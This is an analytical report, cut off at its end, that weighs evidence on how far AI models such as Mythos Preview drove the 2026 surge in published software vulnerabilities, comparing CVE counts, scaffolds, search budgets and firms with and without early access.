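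AI may not have raised the severity scores. Throughout 2026, records naming an AI system as finder were about as likely to be high or critical as other records from the same issuers. Perhaps AI also found many of the flaws in those other records, or severity was rising for some other reason. Google's analysis did find that AI-discovered vulnerabilities were more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on someone else's machine, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*.

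### How many records name an AI system

Lbath and colleagues counted a record as AI-found if its credit, or a list published by an AI lab or vendor, named an AI system or the organization operating it. They found 268 such records for 2025 and 2,290 for the first ten months of 2026:

2,290 − 268 = 2,022

2,022 ÷ 50,111 = 4.0% of the increase

If the 268 covers all of 2025, the comparable figure for January to October is lower and the share is somewhat higher, but at most 4.6%.

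Around 4% is a lower bound on AI's part, and probably a very loose one. Only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and the number that do was 2.1 times the number a year earlier. That works out to about 38,600 records with a named finder in 2026 and 18,400 in 2025. The other 29,900 new records, about 60% of the increase, credit nobody. Even a named finder may have used AI without mentioning it. (A small error in the other direction is possible, since a flaw that someone at an AI security company found by hand could count as AI-found.)

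The share of records naming an AI system stayed between 2.4 and 2.8% in every quarter of 2026, while the monthly total nearly quadrupled. If AI had caused almost all of that growth and finders had kept naming their tools at the same rate, the share should have risen noticeably. Either other kinds of discovery also grew, or AI became so ordinary that fewer finders mentioned it. Curl's experience fits the second explanation, because by April almost all reports to the project showed signs of AI use.

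Some people who handle these records think AI's share is much higher. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck said that AI drives "a majority of what we're seeing", according to KIberblick. To account for just over half of the increase, AI would need to have found about 25,000 of the new flaws, or eleven for every record that names an AI system. That is quite possible, since so many records credit nobody. But Bressers's claim is the judgment of someone who sees many reports, and no one has published a count to support it.

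### Tracing records to Anthropic

In April, shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, VulnCheck tried to find out which published vulnerabilities Anthropic had discovered. Anthropic had not provided a full list, so VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity searched every CVE record for the word "Anthropic" and read the 75 that contained it.

| Result of the search | Records |
|---|---|
| Flaws in Anthropic's own tools or software connected to them | 35 |
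| Flaws credited to Anthropic's researchers or their partners | 40 |
| Of those 40, flaws explicitly tied to Project Glasswing | 1 |

Of the 40 credited flaws, 28 were in Firefox and nine in wolfSSL, a library for encrypted connections. The Firefox records came out in February and March, before the Glasswing announcement. Garrity attributed ten of the 40 to work with Calif.io, an independent security firm. He could tie only one record to Glasswing, the one for the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had used as an example.

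The search could not match three other flaws from the announcement, in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and the Linux kernel, because Anthropic's page gave no CVE numbers for them. It also missed the many vulnerabilities that Anthropic was still keeping secret. If a Glasswing partner used Mythos Preview on its own code and credited its employees, or nobody, the record would not contain the word "Anthropic". Issuers also fill in the credits field differently. One OpenSSL record names two researchers from AISLE and one from Anthropic, without indicating who found what or whether they used AI.

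Garrity later added GitHub advisories, changes to the Linux kernel's code and Anthropic's own ledger to his sources, and checked advisories by hand. VulnCheck reported that he had 442 records by November 9, or about 0.5% of the year's total. The increase from 40 comes partly from newly published flaws and partly from the better search. The 0.5% is a reasonable estimate of the share of published vulnerabilities that can be traced to Anthropic, but not of the share found with AI, since many other companies and researchers use AI tools, including Anthropic's models.

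### Other causes

The list had already grown by 21% in 2025, according to GitHub's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*. Growth at the same rate would have added about 8,300 records in the first ten months of 2026, or 17% of the actual increase. Past growth has been uneven, though. Jericho notes that the total rose by more than 6,000 from 2020 to 2021 and then fell by 591 the next year. AI may also have contributed to the 2025 growth, so the whole 17% should not be attributed to other causes.

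APNIC's summary of FIRST's midyear report lists issuers clearing old backlogs as a possible cause of the rise. If third parties had done most of the clearing, their records should have grown the most, but those records probably account for only about a fifth of the increase. Owners could have been clearing backlogs too. This explanation is most plausible for a single issuer with a sudden jump, and VulnCheck, which numbers flaws that others report to it, is one of the six issuers that grew most. It is less plausible that most large issuers decided to clear their backlogs in the same year.

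The Linux kernel team's policy of assigning vulnerability numbers to almost any bug explains less of the rise than it might seem. Epoch AI (2026), which keeps its own count for 21 organizations, notes that the team began issuing numbers in February 2024 and then numbered thousands of fixes it had copied into older versions of Linux. This inflated the totals for 2024 and 2025 as well as 2026. The policy could explain the growth in 2026 only if the team had started numbering bugs even more freely or had published an unusual number of batches. It also could not have raised the totals at Microsoft or Oracle.

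Reporting has also become easier. GitHub lets project owners turn on a private channel for vulnerability reports, and more than 1.7 million repositories have done so, according to GitHub's *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026). This probably brought in reports that people would once have posted openly or never sent. But private reports rose from about 550 a week in January to more than 3,000 a week for most of May. The channel could explain such a sudden rise only if a great many projects turned it on in those few months. GitHub doesn't say how many repositories had it on in January, so this can't be ruled out entirely.

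GitHub's figures rule out a few very active people or projects as the cause of the surge. Garrity quotes a GitHub manager who wrote that no reporter accounted for more than about 3% of the volume and no project for more than about 7%. Lower standards don't seem to be the cause either, since GitHub kept granting 91 to 94% of requests for CVE numbers throughout the surge. In May it received almost 4,000 requests, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. By then its reviewers were weeks behind on many advisories, so a shortage of people to check and publish reports may have held down the number published.

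More software also means more flaws, but new software can't explain the whole increase. gregkh counted 495 records in six months for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which is more than for Oracle. Those records make up only about 1% of the ten-month increase. The amount of software in use did not double in a year, and new software can't account for the larger number of old flaws that surfaced in 2026.

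AI fits the whole breakdown better than any of these other causes. AI tools became available to owners and outsiders at about the same time, and they work on many kinds of software and many types of flaw. In May, Garrity found that Chrome's records were up 563% on the year before and Mozilla's were up 157%. Mozilla has said that it has used AI models since February to find and fix flaws in Firefox. Garrity found no confirmation of which tools Chrome had used, and he warned that not every increase could be attributed to AI. AI is therefore the most likely main cause, but the records don't show whether it accounts for half of the increase or nearly all of it.

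### Many new finders

From January to October 2025, CVE records credited 3,987 distinct finders. In the same months of 2026, they credited 10,326, 2.6 times as many. Finders who had never appeared in a record before received 70% of the credits in 2026, up from 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without a track record can now find vulnerabilities, as capable AI systems become more widely available. Both the timing and the distribution of credits among finders support this interpretation. The number of finders grew faster than the number of credited records, so the average finder was credited on about a fifth fewer records than before. If AI had mainly made a small group of experts more productive, records per finder should have risen.

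But someone credited for the first time isn't necessarily a beginner. The researchers treat each credited name as a finder, and call it new if it appears in no earlier record since 2018. An experienced engineer whose employer starts naming its staff in credits would count as new, and so would a known researcher who uses a different name. GitHub's private reporting channel may also have drawn in programmers who already had the skill but had never requested a CVE number.

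The figures also leave out the 57% of records that credit nobody. A company that uses AI to scan its own products may publish hundreds of vulnerabilities without naming a finder. A few productive teams could therefore account for much of the surge without appearing in the figures.

### Why more records need not mean more danger

Writing in *AI Vulnerability Finding* in November, Schneier (2026) quoted a comment that 3% of all critical vulnerabilities in history had been found in the previous month, and agreed that this was a new world. A reader replied that the flaws had probably been there all along and that people were now fixing them at record speed.

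An increase in published vulnerabilities can make some users safer and others less safe. If the maintainer has fixed a newly published flaw, users who install the update are safer than they were before publication. Users who don't install it may be in more danger, because attackers can now read about the flaw.

A total also counts a flaw in a library on billions of devices the same as one in a plugin that hardly anyone uses. Severity scores don't solve this, because they leave out how many machines are exposed.

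Few of the flaws traced to AI have been used in known attacks. In July, VulnCheck put the share at about 1% (Poireault, 2026, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*). By November, it knew of attacks using two of the 442 vulnerabilities it had traced to Anthropic. About six would be expected if they were exploited at the 1.4% rate for published vulnerabilities in general. Two cases are too few to show that AI-found flaws are less useful to attackers, especially since many of the records were only a few months old.

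## Separating the model from its scaffold and budget

Organizations that searched their software with Mythos Preview soon published many more serious flaws. Epoch AI's count of flaws rated high or critical at 21 notable organizations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI expected further growth, because flaws reach the public record some time after people find them.

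The budget had changed along with the model, and some companies had also built new scaffolds. Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits, and OpenAI's Daybreak program added to the total. Epoch AI argues that earlier models might have found the same flaws if anyone had paid for enough attempts. It therefore leaves open how much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws on a fixed budget, and thinks the model's advantage is more likely to be fewer false alarms and better judgment about which flaws matter.

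This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it. The $100 million was a maximum, and nobody has published how much of it the partners had used by May or what they spent on searching in 2025. Epoch AI also had no comparison group of similar organizations without early access.

### How attempts and scaffolds change a count

More attempts produce more findings even when the model stays the same, though each new finding tends to cost more. In the experiment by Galea Curmi and Wilde, GLM-5.3 found an average of 121 security flaws per run at $0.87 each. Its two runs together found 160 distinct flaws, because many appeared in both:

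121 × $0.87 ≈ $105 for one run

160 − 121 = 39 flaws added by a second run

$105 ÷ 39 ≈ $2.70 for each added flaw

Doubling the spending raised the number of flaws found by about a third. If Glasswing's partners used their credits to search the same code repeatedly, spending would have had to rise much faster than findings. The two could have risen at a similar rate if the partners moved on to code that nobody had searched before.

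Some of the gain from a better scaffold can come from spending more. Galea Curmi and Wilde gave four models either minimal or much fuller instructions for the same search. With the fuller instructions, GLM-5.1 found 71.5 flaws per run instead of 30.5, but a run cost $71 instead of $13. The share of its reports that failed review also rose, from 13% to 28%. The researchers suggest that weaker models stop too early when they have only minimal instructions. If so, part of the gain came from doing more work. GPT-5.5 improved only from 80 to 86.5 flaws per run, and each run cost about 9% more.

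They also tried adding an automatically generated map of how the code's functions connect. Together, the fuller instructions and the map improved the severity-weighted results of Gemma 4, a small open-weight model, by 86% and those of GPT-5.5 by 2%. These figures are rough, because there were only two runs of each and a model's count could change by a third between runs. Still, a scaffold that greatly helps small models may do little for the strongest ones.

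### AISLE's tests of cheap models

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement, Stanislav Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the surrounding system matters more than the model. Fort founded AISLE, which sells AI security tools. He divides the work into separate jobs, such as choosing which code to examine, spotting flaws and weeding out false alarms. He thinks ability at these jobs is "jagged", meaning that it doesn't rise steadily with a model's size or price. A company could therefore run cheap models over all its code and make up for weaker reasoning with wider coverage.

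To test this, AISLE showed eight small or cheap models the function containing the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured. All eight recognized the flaw, including one that used only 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was much harder, and only one of eight models explained it fully. Qwen3 32B, which had rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly, classified the OpenBSD code as secure.

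Fort acknowledged that the models had received the right function, often with hints, and called the results an upper bound on how well they would do in an unaided search. A reader then noticed that one model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the fixed version of the code. When AISLE tested seven models on the fixed version, they raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right every time.

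The false alarms make the eight-out-of-eight result less impressive. The models had explained the real flaw correctly, so they weren't just guessing, but most couldn't tell when it was gone. Fort took this as further evidence that the system around the model is important, because it has to catch such mistakes.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, describes a deliberately simple scanner that examines every file in a codebase with a cheap model and rechecks the results. AISLE first tried it with six models on the file containing the FreeBSD flaw, running each model three times. The models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the fixed file in one of 18. GPT-OSS-20b, which had failed every run on the fixed function, now passed all three, so the scaffold may well have helped. However, AISLE seems to have counted only reports of the known flaw, and the models may have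 raised other false alarms about the same file.

AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files, with OpenAI's smallest model. Hundreds of reports survived the automatic recheck. AISLE's staff, helped by coding assistants, examined the 30 to 40 highest-ranked reports and reported several bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer had confirmed one, and the project's security team was investigating another that was about 26 years old. The model fees for this scan, a scan of OpenBSD and all of AISLE's tests totaled less than $100.

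The scan showed that a very cheap model can find new bugs in an actively maintained operating system. It is much less clear whether the model can compete with Mythos Preview. Fort doesn't say how many of the 30 to 40 were real bugs, or whether the known FreeBSD flaw would have ranked high enough for anyone to look at it. Fort also doesn't claim that the scanner found the OpenBSD flaw, and writes that it would probably miss many of the flaws AISLE found earlier with its full system.

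### Searching a file instead of a function

The security company Semgrep replied that pointing a model at the faulty function removes the hard part of the job. Semgrep also sells code-scanning tools, so neither firm is a neutral judge. Its *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested five models with eight runs per task, first giving them the whole file containing each flaw and then only the faulty function. No model completely explained either flaw when given the whole file.

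David and Gervais (2026) ran a similar test at University College London, reported in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*. They chose six flaws that Anthropic had publicly attributed to Mythos Preview or that they could link to it with high confidence. Three models were given the right file or files and three attempts at each flaw. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 5 of 18 attempts, a model labeled Claude Opus 4.7 in one, and Kimi K2 in none. The identifier given for the Claude model belongs to Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, and the Kimi model was an early preview, so only the GPT-5.5 result is much use for judging the models of 2026.

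| Test | Code the model received | FreeBSD flaw recognized | OpenBSD flaw fully explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, first test | Faulty function, with hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models |
| Semgrep, three leading commercial models | Faulty function | 24 of 24 runs | 1 of 24 runs |
| Semgrep, same three models | Whole file | 2 of 24 runs | 0 of 24 runs |
| David and Gervais, three models | Whole file or files | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
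| Fort, second test | Whole file | 13 of 18 runs | Not reported |

The drop from 24 runs to 2 in Semgrep's test is strong evidence that much of the difficulty is finding the right place. The drop also partly reflects strict scoring, since a run counted only if the right function was the model's main finding. Claude Opus 4.6 reached the right function in seven of eight whole-file runs, but named a different problem first each time.

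Fort's second test is the exception among the whole-file results. AISLE had tuned its scanner for memory errors in C and C++, which include the FreeBSD flaw, and already knew about that flaw. Semgrep's researchers also got better results when ordinary software selected promising code before a model examined it. The two companies agree that narrowing the search helps a great deal, but they disagree about how much of the success to attribute to a cheap model when a person or another program has done the narrowing.

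None of these tests included Mythos Preview, and all of them used flaws associated with it. That puts other models at a disadvantage, because different models find different flaws. In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, the most productive pairing found only 60% of the 265 known security flaws in two runs, and 14% of the flaws were each found by only one model. A test made entirely of one model's discoveries would give that model a perfect score and give other models no credit for flaws that only they found.

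A few failed runs are also weak evidence that a model can't find a flaw. A model with a 5% chance of success in each run would fail eight runs in a row about two thirds of the time (0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66). Anthropic made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD but hasn't reported how many examined the relevant file, so outsiders can't compare the chance of success per run.

False alarms matter more in a real search than in these tests because most of the code being searched has no serious flaw. If a scanner wrongly flagged 1% of 35,000 such files, people would have 350 worthless reports to check. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) found false-positive rates of 15 to 46% for leading models judging single functions. The paper mainly promotes a specialized model, for which it reports a rate of 9.7%. Rates for isolated functions also may not apply to an agent that can run the program. But even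 a 9.7% rate would be unworkable for a scanner that reported everything it suspected.

### A fixed number of attempts

Anthropic's own tests get closer to isolating the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with two predecessors on about a thousand open-source projects. Anthropic ran each model once on each of roughly 7,000 places where these programs take in data, and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-level severity scale.

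Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes at the two lowest severity levels, while Mythos Preview caused 595 without any extra attempts. Mythos Preview also caused a few much more severe crashes. Anthropic had it search for new flaws with the same simple scaffold used for earlier models, so a new scaffold doesn't explain those discoveries.

But the same number of runs can cost much more with one model than with another. Fort estimated that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much per token as Opus 4.6. Opus might have matched Mythos Preview if it had been given five times as many runs, though repeated runs would have found many of the same crashes. A crash is not necessarily a vulnerability. The results also come from the company that makes all three models.

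Even so, this comparison is better evidence than Schneier's unsupported claim in June that it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Without data from equal searches, outsiders can't establish that the models are equally good or measure the difference between them.

### Firefox with two models

Firefox provides the most striking comparison between models on the same software. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks in early 2026. In April, Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found during a first evaluation of Mythos Preview. That is about 12 times as many, but the two searches differed in several ways.

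| | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the search | Anthropic | Mozilla |
| Scaffold | Anthropic's | Mozilla's own, built after February |
| Code searched | Nearly 6,000 C++ files, starting with the JavaScript engine | Areas chosen by Mozilla's staff and software |
| Length of search | Two weeks | Not published |
| Vulnerabilities | 22 | 271 |
| Rated high severity | 14 | 180 |

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits both more capable models and much better techniques for using them. After fixing the first flaws Anthropic reported, Mozilla built a scaffold on its existing fuzzing system. Its engineers started with Opus 4.6, adjusted the scaffold while watching it work, and then ran many searches in parallel. The scaffold was already working when they got access to Mythos Preview.

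With the new scaffold, Opus 4.6 found what Mozilla called an impressive number of previously unknown vulnerabilities, but Mozilla gives no figure. That figure would help this comparison most, especially if Mozilla also published the cost of each search. Without it, we can't separate the effects of the model, the scaffold, the amount of searching and the choice of code on the 12-fold difference.

Mozilla had already fixed most of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, which left fewer for Mythos Preview to find. Mozilla also tested an early version of Mythos Preview, perhaps the preliminary one that did about as well as GPT-5.5 on benchmarks.

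Mozilla's monthly total of security bug fixes began to rise before the Mythos Preview fixes. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs in a typical month of 2025, 60 to 70 in both February and March 2026, and 423 in April. Of the April total, 271 were the Mythos Preview findings in Firefox 150 and 41 came from outside reports. Mozilla says the other 111 were split roughly evenly among further bugs found by Mythos Preview, bugs found by other models in the same system, and bugs found by other methods such as fuzzing.

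Mythos Preview is therefore credited with about 308 of the 423 fixes, or 73%, but other models might have found many of the same flaws if they had searched first or for longer. Outside reports and methods such as fuzzing together produced about 78 fixes, more than twice the usual total from all sources in 2025. People were probably looking harder in general, and some of the outside reporters may have used AI too.

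The comparison also depends on whether one counts bugs or CVE records. Mozilla puts many bugs found by its own staff under one CVE number, and in Firefox 150 three such records covered 316 bugs, including the 271 from the later search. The 22 earlier vulnerabilities each had their own CVE record, so a count of records would show 22 for Opus 4.6 and at most three for the later search.

Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, described the split between scaffold and model as "a cheap 50/50", according to podcast notes on the site jc-aiwiki. This seems to be a casual guess, and the true split would depend on which scaffold is paired with which model. If a good scaffold and a good model each multiply what the other can do, no single percentage can describe each one's contribution.

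### What other partners reported

In May, Anthropic wrote that most of its other partners had each found hundreds of high- or critical-severity flaws within a month, and that several were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Cloudflare, which runs a large network for websites, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. These reports came from companies that Anthropic had selected and given free credits, and Anthropic didn't publish each partner's earlier bug-finding rate or spending.

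In *Project Glasswing: what Mythos showed us* (2026), Cloudflare reports running Mythos Preview on more than fifty of its own code repositories and calls the model a real step forward. Other leading models, run in the same scaffold, found "a fair number" of the same bugs, but they usually fell short when they had to combine several small flaws into a working attack and prove that the danger was real. This fits Epoch AI's view that Mythos Preview's lead is clearer in exploitation than in discovery, though Cloudflare gives no counts for the other models.

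Cloudflare also said that Mythos Preview's findings were easier to check, with clearer steps for reproducing a flaw and fewer vague suspicions. Staff would waste less time on false alarms, so they could fix more flaws even if the model found no more than its rivals. But Cloudflare had used Mythos Preview to improve its scaffold and adapt it to the model's strengths. A rival tested in that scaffold might do worse than in one adapted to it.

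Palo Alto Networks, a security vendor, provides counts that combine results from several models. It scanned more than 130 of its products in about a month and found 75 real vulnerabilities, compared with the 5 to 10 it normally found and published each month, according to Axios' *Palo Alto Networks says new AI models found 7x more vulnerabilities* (2026). Cybersecurity Dive reported 26 new CVE records, against a usual five or so. That is about five times the usual number of CVE records, while the 75 vulnerabilities are 7.5 to 15 times the usual monthly number.

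The company was testing Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber at the same time, and the coverage doesn't break down the results by model or say how many products the company examines in an ordinary month. If the usual number is much smaller than 130, some of the increase comes from searching more software. In its *Defender's Guide to the Frontier AI Impact on Cybersecurity* (2026), Palo Alto Networks says that the models are good at assessing weaknesses when they have the right scaffold.

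### What a finding costs

Cost per finding can help separate a better model from a larger budget, but only if it includes the failed attempts. Carlini and colleagues made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 and found the 27-year-old flaw, along with several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but the researchers say that figure makes sense only in hindsight.

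Nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed, so a buyer would have had to pay for the others too. If the old flaw were the only valuable finding, it would have cost close to $20,000 instead of under $50. If there were 40 equally useful findings, each would have cost up to $500. Neither calculation includes the cost of the staff who checked the results, and the researchers don't say how many of the OpenBSD findings outside reviewers had confirmed.

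Fort's price comparison has a similar problem. It contrasts a cheap model's success on the file containing the known FreeBSD flaw with the tens of thousands of dollars that Anthropic's work cost. Anthropic's money paid for a search, but AISLE already knew the file it tested was faulty. AISLE's kernel scan is a better match because it also covered code without known flaws, but most of the hundreds of reports it produced for $100 in fees went unreviewed.

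Even the total spending is uncertain for Palo Alto Networks. Digital Today, citing a report by The Information, put the company's spending on Mythos at about $1 million. That is about $13,000 for each of the 75 vulnerabilities found, but other models helped find them. A company executive credited Mythos with more than 20 vulnerabilities in three weeks, which would put the cost at up to about $50,000 each. The spending and the findings may also cover different periods.

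In Galea Curmi and Wilde's experiment, by contrast, finding a confirmed security flaw cost between 1 cent and $2.90, depending on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna found more flaws per run than GPT-5.5 (105.5 against 86.5) at less than a tenth of the cost per flaw. These costs include the models' searches and rechecks of their own reports, but not the independent review and practical tests that confirmed the flaws. The software was also very different from a hardened operating system, so the contrast with OpenBSD is weak evidence of which model is better value.

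### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

David and Gervais conclude that the public evidence doesn't yet separate the model's ability from the scaffold and the search budget. They want a comparison with a fixed procedure for choosing files, searching them and checking the results. They also want researchers to set a stopping rule in advance and report every attempt, every candidate and the full cost. Without a stopping rule, researchers can quote the price of one lucky run, of a whole campaign, or of only the part that succeeded.

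They also call for matched files without the flaw. Every file in their test had one, so they could not measure how often the models would report a flaw where there was none. Semgrep also lists an acceptable false-positive rate as important, along with time, cost and consistency. By that standard, a model that needs ten runs could still be worth buying if each run costs a tenth as much as a run of a more expensive model.

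Some researchers already hold most of the setup fixed. Shi and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each task on SWE-Test's fixed targets, with up to 24 hours, one processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. They also used the same scaffold in their controlled comparisons. But one model may still use far more tokens than another in 24 hours, or its tokens may cost more. Equal time limits therefore don't settle Epoch AI's question of which model finds more for the same money.

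Giving every model the same scaffold can also be unfair if it suits one model better. Galea Curmi and Wilde found that adding the code map to the fuller instructions helped Gemma 4 but lowered the number of flaws the other three models found. They recommend fitting the scaffold to the model, which is sensible for a company that wants to find the most flaws for its money. The comparison would then be between whole systems, and a better result could be due to the model, the engineers who adapted the scaffold, or both.

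## Comparing companies with and without early access to the model

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) is the main published attempt to isolate what access to a frontier model does for real software. Anthropic gave some large software makers access to Mythos Preview in spring 2026, while others could not get it. Thomas Mosk of Queen Mary University of London compared the two groups' CVE records before and after the launch. This comparison is a rough substitute for a test that gives companies the same staff, budget and scaffold and changes only the model, since no one has published such a test.

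### How difference-in-differences works

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of early access to the model by taking the change among companies that had access and subtracting the change over the same months among companies that didn't. The change among companies without access is used as an estimate of what would have happened anyway. Subtracting it is meant to remove the effects of everything else that changed in spring 2026, which a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute to the model.

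Mosk's averages make a small example. They show published vulnerabilities per firm per month:

| | October 2025–March 2026 | April–September 2026 | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 firms with access | 29.2 | 115.5 | 3.96 |
| 267 Chinese firms without access | 0.59 | 0.72 | 1.23 |

Subtracting the raw changes would be misleading, because the firms with access published about 50 times as much to begin with. If every firm in the world had grown by 20%, the average firm with access would have added about six vulnerabilities a month and the average Chinese firm about 0.1. Mosk therefore compares proportional growth:

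3.96 ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.2

The firms with access published about 3.2 times as many vulnerabilities as they would have if their numbers had grown at the Chinese firms' rate. (Mosk works in logarithms, which turn this division into a subtraction.)

The calculation depends on the parallel trends assumption. *Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) defines this as the condition that, without the treatment, the outcome would have changed by the same amount on average in both groups. Researchers can't check this directly because they can't observe what Google or Microsoft would have published without Mythos Preview. They can check whether the outcome followed similar trends in both groups before the treatment and whether anything else affected only one group.

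### The firms and the records

The 13 firms with access are the 12 launch partners, including Anthropic, and IBM. IBM announced on May 19 that it had joined. The comparison group has 27 Chinese technology companies that Mosk identified by name, such as Huawei and Lenovo, and 240 smaller Chinese vendors. Anthropic had barred majority Chinese-owned companies from all its models in September 2025, so none of the comparison companies could join Glasswing at launch or later.

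Mosk collected all 176,384 CVE records published from January 2024 to October 2026, and added 720 entries that appear only in China's national database. Each record counts toward every firm whose product it affects, no matter who found the flaw. The main estimate uses the twelve months from October 2025 to September 2026 and adjusts for each firm's usual number of records and for monthly changes common to all firms.

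The month-by-month results use February 2026 as the baseline. March would be a poor baseline because, according to Anthropic, many partners had already been using the model "for several weeks" when it announced the project on April 7.

### More vulnerabilities, of every type

In Mosk's main estimate, early access raised the number of published vulnerabilities by about 120%, or 36 more per firm each month. The uncertainty is large because so few firms had early access. A method suited to small groups gives a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 240%.

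The 120% is much lower than the 220% increase in the worked example because the main estimate gives every firm equal weight, while the averages in the example depend mostly on a few very large firms. Google went from 70 vulnerabilities a month before the launch to 671 a month from June to September, and Microsoft from 100 to 592, while the Linux Foundation's count barely changed. When Mosk used a method that gives more weight to firms with large counts, the increase was about 210%. The lower figure better describes a typical partner, and the higher one better describes the partners' combined output. If each of the 13 firms had 36 extra vulnerabilities a month, the total would be about 470 extra a month, but the averages in the example imply about 1,000.

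For the main estimate, Mosk adds one to each count before taking the logarithm. This keeps months with no vulnerabilities in the data, but it makes growth at firms that rarely publish any look smaller than the same percentage growth at Google. The Chinese total rose by only 23%, so this distortion can't explain most of the result, but it may partly explain why the estimate falls to about 90% when the comparison includes only the 27 larger Chinese firms.

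The increase covered every type of flaw that Mosk examined:

| Type of flaw | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| All | 119% |
| High impact | 151% |
| An automatic test can confirm it | 128% |
| Attackers can use it remotely without an account | 111% |
| No automatic test can confirm it | 105% |
| Memory errors | 90% |
| Present in many versions of the product | 79% |

Memory errors are the easiest type for AI systems to check, because they often crash the program. If Mythos Preview had only found easy crashes, this category should have grown much more than the others, but it didn't. The margins of error are too wide to rank the types, though. "High impact" is a broad label that covers any flaw whose potential damage is above the median for all CVE records. About half of these firms' vulnerabilities met that definition before the launch.

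### Where the extra vulnerabilities came from

It looks unlikely that the firms simply released many flaws they already knew about. Mosk tested this by measuring the time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the record. The number of vulnerabilities that had waited more than 90 days did not increase, while the number with shorter waits rose sharply. The median wait at the firms with access fell from 75 days to 22. However, a short wait doesn't prove that the discovery was recent, because a company may reserve a number only when its fix is ready.

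The credits raise a harder question. Mosk combined the CVE list with vendors' advisories and other sources to find out who discovered each flaw.

| Finder | Before, per firm per month | After | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm's own staff | 3.9 | 31.9 | 32% |
| Outsiders | 17.9 | 54.0 | 42% |
| Unknown | 7.3 | 29.7 | 26% |

Mosk calls the eightfold rise in the firms' own discoveries the most direct evidence that the model produced new information. That seems right, but outsiders contributed more of the increase than the firms did, and most of them had no access to Mythos Preview. Outsiders' reports about these firms' products also grew faster than their reports about Chinese products, by an estimated 92%. Some of these outsiders worked for other Glasswing partners or for Anthropic. The rest presumably used public AI tools or older methods, so the firms' early access probably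 doesn't explain all of the 120%.

The comparison is also weakest for the firms' own discoveries. The Chinese firms' records credited almost no discoveries to internal staff before the launch, so there is hardly any growth to subtract, and the result is close to a simple before-and-after comparison. The same pattern would appear if firms had started publishing flaws they once fixed silently, and CVE records can't rule this out. But that change would probably have added many minor flaws, and the share of high-impact flaws did not fall.

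### Whether the firms were already on a different path

Anthropic did not choose its partners at random. They are huge American companies with large security teams, and they might have pulled ahead of Chinese router makers in 2026 even without Mythos Preview. Mosk first addresses this with a placebo test that treats April 2025 as the launch date. The test finds no effect, so the method doesn't produce a large increase every spring. But capable AI tools for finding vulnerabilities were far less common then, and the placebo test can't detect other causes that first appeared in 2026.

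Mosk also compared the groups month by month before the launch and found no statistically significant difference in their trends, but the estimates are imprecise. In some earlier months, the firms with access were as much as 38% below their February level relative to the Chinese firms, which isn't small compared with the effect Mosk wants to measure. According to *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025), such tests often lack the power to detect trends that differ.

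Mosk extended the data back to January 2024 and let the firms with access follow their own trend, which grew about 1.8% a month faster than the other firms'. Allowing for this lowered the estimated effect of access only to about 99%. Dropping any single firm left an increase of about 100 to 140%, so the result doesn't depend on Google or Microsoft alone.

Claude Opus 4.6 complicates the comparison more seriously, because Anthropic released it to ordinary customers in February 2026 and Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk reran the analysis with a separate effect starting that month, the increase attributed to Mythos Preview fell from 119% to 63%, with another 57% dating from February. The effect of Mythos Preview remains, as Mosk writes, but about half of the combined growth is now attributed to the earlier period. The method that gives large firms more weight still attributes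 most of the growth to Mythos Preview, an increase of about 180%.

Partners' early use of Mythos Preview in March makes this split uncertain. The effect that starts in February also covers March, so it may include some of what partners found with Mythos Preview. The main estimate treats March as a month before access, which would also understate Mythos Preview's effect. However, these firms' vulnerabilities had typically been published 75 days after they were reserved, so many of the flaws published in March had probably been found before the partners got Mythos Preview, perhaps with Opus 4.6.

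Other tools arrived at nearly the same time as Mythos Preview, including Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 in April. Palo Alto Networks' *The Clock Is Running* (2026) mentions that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber a week after Anthropic restricted Mythos, and describes Palo Alto's tests of such models. Mosk's dates aren't enough to distinguish the effects of these tools from those of Mythos Preview.

### Whether Chinese firms are a fair comparison

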